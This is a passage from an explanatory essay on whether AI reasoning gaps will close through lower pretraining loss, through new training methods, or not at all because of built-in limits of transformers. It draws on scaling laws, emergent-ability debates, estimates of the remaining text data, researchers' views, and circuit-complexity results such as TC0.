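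The heads of the leading companies have made broader versions of this claim. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Those resources include inference compute, and the logarithm means that each equal step in intelligence takes several times more resources than the last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that more training smoothly improves results across a range of cognitive tasks. As an illustration, he wrote that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Both executives raise money on this expectation, so their confidence alone is weak evidence.

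Pachocki gives pretraining a more central place than either of them, and thinks that other techniques mostly make use of what it creates. In a Nature interview reported by The Decoder, he described pretraining as the stage that builds a "world model", a kind of internal map of reality. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. On both accounts, the base model limits what the later stages can achieve.

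### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. To predict text well enough, a model has to represent whatever produced the text, including the writer's reasoning.
2. Loss falls predictably as pretraining grows.
3. New abilities appear as loss falls.
4. A remaining reasoning gap therefore marks a level of loss that no model has reached yet.

A short puzzle shows why someone might believe the first step. Suppose a model reads this passage: "Ana, Ben and Caro own one pet each: a cat, a dog and a parrot. Ana's pet has feathers. Caro does not own the dog. The dog belongs to". The next word is "Ben".

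A model that has learned only grammar will spread its probability over thousands of words. One that has also learned that stories reuse their characters might give each of the three names a third, for a loss of 1.10 on that word. If it also connects feathers with the parrot, it can rule out Ana and give the other two names half each, for a loss of 0.69. A model that uses the last clue as well can give "Ben" 98%, for a loss of 0.02. A model that used the shortcut of picking the name mentioned closest to the dog would favor Caro, and if it gave "Ben" only 5%, its loss would be 3.00. Memorizing doesn't help much either, because there are far too many possible combinations of names, pets and clues.

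This step in the argument does not limit models to human ability. To predict the results in a chemistry paper, a model would need to know how the chemicals behave, which the chemist may not have known before doing the experiment.

But the puzzle shows only that reasoning would lower the loss, not that training will find the reasoning with a practical amount of compute. Words like "Ben" also make up a small part of most text. In lecture slides on scaling, the researcher Jason Wei describes the extreme difficulty of predicting some words as a bottleneck. With thirty owners and thirty pets, a base model would have to work through all the clues before writing a word. A reasoning model can write out the intermediate steps first, but that uses inference compute and is usually combined with reinforcement learning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026),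 Pachocki's essay acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce the perplexity a model achieves. Some gaps could therefore close with no change in loss, which is a problem for the fourth step.

The second step has the most evidence behind it, from the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022. However, a loss that falls over time may not be falling because of compute. OpenAI's new curve, on which Cotra and Denain found the recent acceleration, plots loss against date, and Raschka wants to see it plotted against training compute instead. The two plots may well look different. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. GPT-4.5 used roughly 10^26, by the estimates given earlier.

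Much of the recent improvement probably came from better data and algorithms. That is consistent with Pachocki's argument, which is about lowering the loss by any method, but it weakens the case that the same methods with more chips would be enough.

### From lower loss to new abilities

The third step is the weakest because no reliable law connects loss to scores on particular tasks, though the two are related. Kaplan says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In Ivanov's study of 19 open models, the base model's loss and the release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material. But release date explained part of the variation, since newer models scored higher at the same loss.

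Four OpenAI models show both effects. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own index, as oaoage reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair for testing the effect of pretraining, because neither is a reasoning model. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points, as this view predicts, though GPT-4.5 came out nine months later and may also have had better post-training. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Lower loss does seem to improve ability, but it was not the largest source of improvement in this period.

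An average score could also rise while one particular gap stayed open. Supporters of scaling respond by pointing to emergent abilities, which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On simple arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. In a translation example from Wei's slides, two small models asked to put "I like to play soccer and tennis" into Spanish repeated the English sentence, and the next size up translated it. If abilities arrive like this, a flat score is poor evidence that a gap is permanent, because the next model might close it.

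*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and gets credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95%, 77%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3's arithmetic answers partial credit, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under just two measures, both all-or-nothing.

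This reply is less damaging to the scaling view than its title suggests. If the underlying ability improves smoothly, it should be easier to forecast, and scaling is working even where the scores look flat. The jump in scores also matters to users, because an invoice total with only four of its five digits correct is of little use to them.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain everything. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data and found that those with the same loss did about equally well on benchmarks, whatever their size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, even under measures that gave partial credit. This is probably the best direct evidence that a gap can indicate that a model's loss is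 still too high. However, the models were small by current standards, and the researchers identified the thresholds only after seeing the results.

### Whether anyone can say which ability comes next

Critics also complain that Pachocki's essay explains results in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis", as Mowshowitz reports. If nobody can name in advance the loss at which a capability will appear, the fourth step can attribute any failure to a loss that is still too high, whether the model can't solve the pet puzzle or can't run a company.

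Soon after GPT-3 appeared, *Predictions for GPT-N* extrapolated its results on 63 benchmarks to forecast how larger models would perform. It had only eight model sizes to work from, and it warned that extrapolating many orders of magnitude further was "dangerous". OpenAI did better in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, where it used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems. Yudkowsky's objection still mostly stands, because OpenAI could do this only for a task on which the small models already had some success. It is much harder to predict the loss at which a model will begin to prove open conjectures.

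One skeptic's forecast now looks wrong. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) set out the enthusiasts' argument in order to reject it. He predicted that larger models would more easily produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that they would stay weak at such reasoning and "little will come of it". The mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that prediction, but they don't show that pretraining alone was enough, because the models that produced them also had reinforcement learning and long chains of thought.

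Some people who were impressed by GPT-3 also distrust perplexity as a guide. The forum comment *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* calls the focus on perplexity "cargo cult mystical thinking". It describes progress as a stack of S-curves, each of which flattens out, so the overall trend stays smooth only if new curves keep arriving. If that is right, the past trend reflects inventions that arrived in time and doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

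### What would count against it

According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI's models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once the loss fell below 0.8, and began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a forecast that could prove wrong. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would raise the typical probability of the correct token from about 47% to 50%, but nobody could predict the new abilities from that figure alone.

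If OpenAI reaches that range, post-trains the model at least as well as the previous ones, and gets nothing new of importance, the forecast will have failed. "Transformative" is vague enough that people would probably argue about the result. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes, including the metric's detachment from "actionable evaluations" and an unknown floor. If the floor were just below the current loss, the fourth step would have little room left.

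A stricter test would look at a single reasoning gap. A researcher could write pet puzzles with more owners and fresh names, give them to a series of base models with steadily lower loss, and record the probability that each model assigns to the right name. This would show gradual progress that all-or-nothing scoring hides. If the probability stayed at the level of guessing across a large fall in loss, that would be evidence against the third step, at least for this kind of problem. Supporters could still cite the results of Du and colleagues and reply that the threshold might be at an even lower loss. To make that reply testable, they would have to name the threshold before anyone trained the next model.

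The gap might instead close only when a developer adds reinforcement learning or lets the model think for longer, with the loss unchanged. That would refute the claim that closing the gap required a lower loss, but it would be consistent with Altman's version of the view, which counts the resources used to run a model as well as those used to train it.

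## The case that the limits are temporary and need new methods

Many researchers accept that bigger pretraining runs have disappointed, but still expect the remaining reasoning gaps to close. They think that as one way of using compute yields less, another takes over. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Amodei describing the field's history this way. He says companies mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and added reinforcement learning in 2024.

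People who hold this view disagree about what causes the limits. Some blame shortages of text, chips and researchers' attention, and expect existing methods to work again once these shortages ease. Others think an idea is missing, so more of these resources would not be enough.

### How much text is left

Pretraining needs text as well as chips, and the supply of text grows much more slowly than the supply of chips. The best-known estimate of when text will run short is *Will we run out of data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2022 they expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected training sets to reach the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032. The date moved partly because carefully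 filtered web pages turned out to be about as useful as curated text.

By a rough calculation, a tenfold uncertainty about the amount of text moves the date by only a few years. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, and with six operations per parameter per token, training compute is 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so ten times the text is enough for a hundred times the compute. If training compute grows twelvefold every two years, as it roughly did from 2022 to 2026, a hundredfold increase takes less than four years.

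The table starts from GPT-4.5, at about 10^26 training operations in February 2025. Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, do best with more training text per active parameter. The last column assumes 120 tokens per active parameter.

| Usable text | Dense model runs out at | Sparse model runs out at |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 30 × GPT-4.5's compute (late 2027) | 5 × (mid-2026) |
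| 300 trillion tokens | 270 × (mid-2029) | 45 × (early 2028) |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3,000 × (mid-2031) | 500 × (early 2030) |

These dates depend on the growth rate, which not every company has kept to. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so the supply of text may last longer for Anthropic.

Developers can also train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as training on new text, but that further passes helped less and less. The figure of 300 trillion already includes such reuse, so reuse is unlikely to postpone the dates much further.

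Synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model, could help more. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can throw out the wrong answers. Elsewhere, a model that learns from its own output may produce less varied text, a problem called model collapse. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* says that models generating their own training data could bring a sudden breakthrough, but it gives no particular reason to expect one soon and predicts a more gradual effect.

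A third reply is to have the model learn more from each page. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) proposes letting the model reason about ordinary text and rewarding it for how well it predicts what comes next, so that nobody has to write tasks or mark answers. This makes up for a shortage of text by using more compute, because the model writes out its thoughts on material that it would otherwise just read. It is unclear whether this is a good use of compute, since a developer could spend the same amount on a larger model, which would predict the text better without writing anything out.

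### Chips and attention

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI training, attributes the slowdown mainly to hardware. By his estimates, the largest training systems had about 24,000 chips in 2022, 100,000 faster ones in 2024, and 400,000 even faster ones in 2026, making the 2026 system about 140 times as powerful as the 2022 one. GPT-4.5 was trained on a 2024-type system and used perhaps three times as much compute as the newer models that customers compared it with. He argues that one can infer very little from a threefold difference about the systems that companies might build by 2028 to 2030, which could have 120 to 250 times the compute behind GPT-4.5.

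Memory was also a constraint. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens per answer, which is slow and expensive if the model is too big for one server. The standard eight-chip servers of early 2025 had up to about 1.5 terabytes of memory, while the 72-chip racks that replaced them have nearly 14, enough to run a very large model with long chains of thought. On this account, a model with both GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reasoning wasn't practical until the racks arrived. GPT-6 Astra, which combined large-scale pretraining with reinforcement learning, fits this account.

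Nesov expects this to slow down around the end of the decade for lack of money. The cost of the largest training systems has grown about sixfold every two years, and a site for the next step would cost around $200 billion. He also regards the recent growth in reinforcement learning as a one-time boost, which ends when developers use as much compute for it as for pretraining. After that, both would grow only as fast as the total budget.

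Raschka thinks pretraining never plateaued and was simply "boring", while reinforcement learning and harnesses got most of the attention. He expects the big laboratories to keep investing in pretraining, with some gains from dull decisions such as how much code to include in the training text. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether researchers moved to reinforcement learning because it was fashionable or because an extra month of work there improved the model more.

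### Learning from fewer examples

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, is the best-known advocate of the other strand. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling. He said pretraining had given companies a low-risk way to invest, because they knew more compute and data would produce a better model, but that the data is finite. He agreed that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but did not think it would transform everything.

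Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asks the listener to imagine two students, one who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose reinforcement learning tasks with the benchmarks in mind. That would help explain how a model can score so well and still introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

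Someone who took in 40,000 tokens of language a day would reach about 220 million by the age of fifteen. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion, nearly 70,000 times as many. The teenager knows far less than the model but, as Sutskever puts it, knows it more deeply.

One reply is that evolution did the training in advance. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He concludes that people must have a better way of learning. This inference is central to his case, but it is not conclusive. A person who learns algebra may be reusing much older abilities, such as a sense of space or the habit of planning ahead. Sutskever also admits that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case the human advantage might partly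 come from scale.

Sutskever names one improvement, the value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model that takes thousands of steps learns nothing until it produces a solution. With a value function, it could learn from a dead end as soon as it recognized one, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. But Sutskever thinks a value function would only save compute, since a model could learn the same things more slowly without one. He says he has opinions about the deeper fix but can't discuss them freely.

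### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, had given Patel a longer list of deficits a month earlier, in *AGI is still a decade away*. He said AI agents could not yet do the work of an intern because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and lacked continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn from one task to the next. He called the problems "tractable" but difficult and expected solving them to take about ten years, an estimate he based on intuition from some 15 years in the field.

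Karpathy views pretraining more favorably than Sutskever does. He thinks it both fills the model with knowledge and builds the internal machinery for solving problems. He would like to keep the machinery, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove much of the knowledge, because models rely on what they remember and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. If he is right, pretraining helps close reasoning gaps by building this machinery, but also helps keep them open by encouraging models to rely on memory. Karpathy is also wary of comparing models with people as Sutskever does, because evolution produced brains and training a model is a different process.

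Patel offered some arithmetic to explain why models don't learn on the job. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text. It keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in the current conversation, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares what the parameters store to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the working memory to having the page open. The model loses this working memory when the conversation ends.

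The two strands disagree most directly here. Sutskever and Karpathy think a model that can't keep what it learns is missing something basic, but what it lacks might be memory chips. At 40,000 tokens a day, three years of work comes to about 44 million tokens, which is 44 times the one-million-token context that some companies offered in 2025. If a model could hold all that and had enough reinforcement learning to use it well, it might learn a job without changing its parameters. Nobody has shown that this works. It would also leave each copy of the model with its own experience, whereas Sutskever imagines copies that learn different jobs and pool what they know.

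Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in December 2025 for scaling current systems as far as possible, because they would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He still thought AGI would probably need one or two more breakthroughs.

### Sutskever and Karpathy in 2026

In July 2026, SSI announced a partnership that would give it ten times more compute. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the NVIDIA (2026) press release. This largely fits what he had told Patel earlier. He had said that a new idea rarely needs the most compute for its first test, and that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips each, but that building the best system takes much more.

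Outsiders can't tell whether Sutskever is right. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he said only that the research concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that SSI had released no notable models or papers. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one of the company's investors expected a first model within days. It added, largely from rumor, that the model apparently updated its own parameters as it read, which would be continual learning of the kind Sutskever had described. The launch does not seem to have happened.

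Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). The move suggests that he doesn't think pretraining is finished. This fits what he told Patel, because he had never said it was finished and the job is to improve the method. His timetable looks more doubtful. Less than a year after he said that agents couldn't replace an intern, early users of GPT-6 Astra were calling it a fully capable engineer, though only for software.

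### What this view predicts, and whether anything could refute it

Researchers could test these views by inventing a card game and counting how many example hands a model must see before it plays by the rules. If more scale is enough, that number should fall steadily as pretraining runs grow. Sutskever's view implies that it should stay far above the human number through much larger runs, then drop when someone finds a better way to train. If the limits are built into language models, it should stay high under any training method. Nesov's and Raschka's position is harder to tell apart from the view that scale is enough, because they also expect scaling to keep working, at a pace set by the supply of chips, text and money.

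Capability rose from GPT-4o to o3 with hardly any change in pretraining loss, which is a good precedent for making progress by changing methods. The faster fall in loss since early 2026 counts against the view that pretraining had few gains left, unless new methods caused that fall.

A critic could fairly object that always expecting a new method fits any outcome, since a stall can be blamed on the old method and a recovery credited to a new one. Karpathy says that the field has changed direction two or three times in his career, with "almost surprising regularity". That is a reason to expect another change, but it doesn't guarantee that the change will close any particular gap. The timing of progress wouldn't be strong evidence of whether a new method was responsible, either. Redwood Research notes that companies are constantly moving to bigger clusters and sometimes scaling up new training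 strategies, so a valuable new method might just continue the existing steady trend, with no plateau or jump.

The best way to test whether a gap needs a new method is to name the gap and the missing ability in advance, then train two models with the same compute, one with the old method and one with the new. If only the new method closes the gap, its supporters were right about that gap, but if a larger run of the old method also closes it, the new method wasn't necessary. Sutskever has named poor generalization as a gap, and he thinks a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform matters. He has kept his method secret, so for now only his company, SSI, could run the comparison.

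## The case that the limits are built into language models

Some researchers expect certain reasoning gaps to persist despite larger training runs and better training methods. They attribute these gaps to the design of language models, which are neural networks that learn from examples, predict text and do a fixed amount of computation for each token. Gary Marcus doubts that such networks learn abstract rules, Yann LeCun doubts that text can teach a model how the world works, and François Chollet doubts that high test scores show intelligence. Complexity theorists have proved limits on what a language model can compute before it generates any text.

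### How common the view is

In an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. This is the figure people usually cite. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a panel of 24 researchers found basic shortcomings in current architectures in the accompanying report, including weak long-term planning and causal reasoning, and no ability to learn continuously.

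The 76% probably overstates support for the view that the limits are built in. The question covered all current approaches to AI, not just language models, and AGI requires much more than closing a few reasoning gaps. Sutskever, who expects a better way of training to fix the problem, could also have answered "unlikely". The survey also came before GPT-5 and the mathematical results of 2026. Better benchmark scores might not have changed many minds, though, since 75% of respondents thought a lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems was holding back research (AAAI, 2025).

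### Rules that hold for every case

Marcus has made his argument since 1998, when he wrote that "universals are pervasive in language and reasoning". A universal is a rule that holds for every member of a class. He found that the neural networks of the time could not reliably extend such rules beyond their training examples.

In one of his demonstrations, he trained a network to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who has seen these examples and is then given 1111 will usually answer 1111, but the network tended to answer 1110. The part of the network that produced the last digit had never needed to produce a 1, so it had learned to produce 0 every time.

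An ordinary computer program that copies *x* doesn't have this problem, because *x* can stand for any number. Marcus wants AI to combine neural networks with such symbolic machinery, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In his view, more pretraining makes unfamiliar cases rarer but doesn't change how the network handles them. He has called this failing "principled", meaning that it follows from how the networks learn.

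Researchers at Arizona State University trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles, so that they could control exactly what the models had seen. They described chain-of-thought reasoning as a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, the range of cases covered in training. When GPT-5 came out, Marcus cited the new study and said it had found his old problem in "the latest, greatest models", which it had not tested. Training small models is a good way to show that the weakness exists, but it can't show whether the weakness survives in a model thousands of times larger.

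Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* makes the usual reply that later versions of GPT quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus conceded that for any given example "the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. The fixed examples fit both views, since a larger model may have learned the rule or may just have seen more cases. Rewording the problems would help distinguish these possibilities, but outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

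Some small-scale evidence supports combining neural and symbolic methods. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a puzzle solver with no neural network that costs a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Paired with the previous year's winning neural solver, it reached 31.53% on a contest leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They conclude that the two kinds of method work better together than separately. That may be right, but combining two solvers that make different mistakes often helps, whatever methods they use.

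### Predicting text and modeling the world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to text prediction rather than to neural networks. He argues that planning requires a world model, meaning one that predicts the results of the system's possible actions. Text is a poor source for such a model because writers leave out what everybody knows, such as that a cup falls when someone pushes it off a table.

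In early 2024 Yann LeCun compared a language model with a four-year-old. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes of data a second. The total is roughly 10^15 bytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest models of the time. If he is right, more pretraining on text would not make up the difference.

The comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because most of what the eye sends to the brain is repetitive. People blind from birth also reason well, so reasoning can't depend on visual data, though touch and movement may still matter.

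There is also direct evidence that predicting sequences can produce a world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, but they could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's next moves changed to match.

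But a model trained this way can also be wrong in ways that don't show in normal use. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its routes contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy dropped to about 67%. The model did well until something changed, which is close to Marcus's complaint. Both experiments used small models that had seen only one kind of data, so they show what is possible but not whether it happens in a frontier model.

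LeCun also argues that if every token has some chance of introducing an error the model can't correct, long answers will almost always be wrong. The argument is weakest in assuming that models can't correct their errors. Reasoning models often do so later in the chain of thought, and reinforcement learning rewards them when the final answer is right. If errors could only accumulate, longer chains of thought should have made models worse, but they brought much of the improvement in o1 and o3.

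LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which is trying to build systems that predict an abstract description of what happens next rather than the exact words or pixels. Success would show that another kind of system can reason, but it wouldn't show that language models can't learn to.

### Skill and the speed of learning

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a different argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can buy skill at almost any single task with enough practice data or built-in knowledge, so a high score at chess tells us little about how well the system would learn a new game. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and technical terms, his formula is roughly:

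intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty is greater when the task is less like anything the learner has practiced. If Sutskever's two students had started with the same background and reached the same standard, the one who practiced for 100 hours would be much more intelligent by this definition than the one who practiced for 10,000. Extra pretraining and reinforcement learning both increase the denominator, so scores could rise from one generation of models to the next while intelligence, in this sense, stayed the same or fell.

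The definition doesn't show that language models must be slow learners. GPT-3 could already learn simple tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text may still learn quickly afterwards. Many users also don't care how a model got its skill if it can already do their accounts. The difference between having a skill and being able to learn one quickly matters more when the task is new.

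Chollet has treated this as something to test. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, came out in 2026, he guessed that a frontier model would take about a year to master it, depending on how hard companies targeted it. GPT-6 Astra took about six months, scoring 63%, or 99% with a different harness. Chollet acknowledged that this was about twice as fast as he had expected. His caveat about targeting still applies. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, the result is partly evidence of skill rather than fast learning.

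### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The most rigorous argument concerns a transformer's depth, which is its number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once and passes its results to the next. The developer sets the number of layers in advance, so the model takes the same number of sequential steps before writing its next token whether the question has ten words or ten thousand.

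Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many steps have to happen one after another.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. The circuits can get wider for longer inputs, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They can use AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These circuits can do a lot, including multiplying long numbers and sorting lists.

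William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, in a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that the precision of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Larger pretraining runs cannot remove this limit, because the proof covers every possible setting of the parameters. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC0.

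For this to matter, some problem that people care about has to be outside TC0. The standard candidate is a shuffling game. Someone puts five different objects in a row, reads out a long list of swaps ("second and fifth, first and third") and asks for the final order. In the 1980s David Barrington showed that this kind of problem is as hard as any in a class called NC1, which allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the shuffling game in one pass for lists of every length. (Oddly, with four objects the problem is inside TC0.)

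In practice, models may reach this limit only on very long problems. A solver can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one result is left. This takes about ten rounds for a thousand swaps and about twenty for a million. A model with a hundred layers probably has enough layers to do this, although it may never learn the method in training. Running an arbitrary computer program for a thousand steps is harder, because nobody knows a similar shortcut.

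Early models struggled with long chains of operations. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a finding that Codex, an OpenAI programming model from 2021, became two to three times less likely to solve a problem with each text operation added to the chain. A shortage of sequential steps could explain this, but so could getting each operation wrong half the time.

The exact limit also depends on how theorists idealize the model. *LED* (2026) explains that if the precision of the numbers stays constant as the input grows, transformers fall into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity (whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones), though TC0 circuits can. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* calls transformers provably unable to compute parity "regardless of scale". This is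 true of some idealized transformers but doesn't follow for those whose precision grows with the input.

### How writing things down lifts the limit

With a chain of thought, the model runs all its layers again for every token it writes, and it can read what it has already written. In the shuffling game, it can write out the new order after each swap, so it only has to apply one swap at a time. In a second paper, published in 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much writing this takes. The table combines their results with those in *LED* and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, for an input of length *n*.

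| Length of the chain of thought | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do, including the shuffling game |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

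The limit therefore applies to a model that has to answer at once, and using more inference compute to write out intermediate steps removes it. But the theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right parameters, which training may not find. The number of steps also grows with the problem, so a list of ten thousand swaps requires at least ten thousand written steps. If a reasoning model fails even though it has room for a long enough chain, the cause must be something else, such as poor training or accumulated errors.

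### The assumption after autumn 2026

Merrill and Sabharwal's first theorem has been proved outright, and only the claim that the shuffling game is outside TC0 relies on an unproved conjecture, that NC1 is larger than TC0. In August 2026, *Open problems in complexity theory* still listed as a goal the much weaker statement that TC0 leaves out at least one problem in NQP, an enormously larger class. A proof of the conjecture in its usual form would also prove this weaker statement, so that form was still unproved too.

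That autumn, AI models settled many old questions in the field and overturned some widely held beliefs. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that on October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had relied on since 1999. Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables. Experts can evidently be wrong about such assumptions, and a result about extremely long inputs may not affect the inputs people use.

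None of the best-known results decides whether TC0 equals NC1. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but this doesn't bear on circuit depth. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts more closely related results from late November, which included a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and a lower bound for matrix multiplication.

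The matrix proof also seems to contain a result that OpenAI didn't mention. According to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026), it implies that the number of gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows slightly faster than the list. To prove that the shuffling game is outside TC0, someone would have to show something far stronger, that at any fixed depth the number of gates it needs grows faster than every fixed power of the input's length. The assumption therefore remains unproved, though specialists still have hundreds of new proofs to read. If someone refuted it, transformers would still be in TC0, but the shuffling game would be too.

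### When a model writes its own symbols

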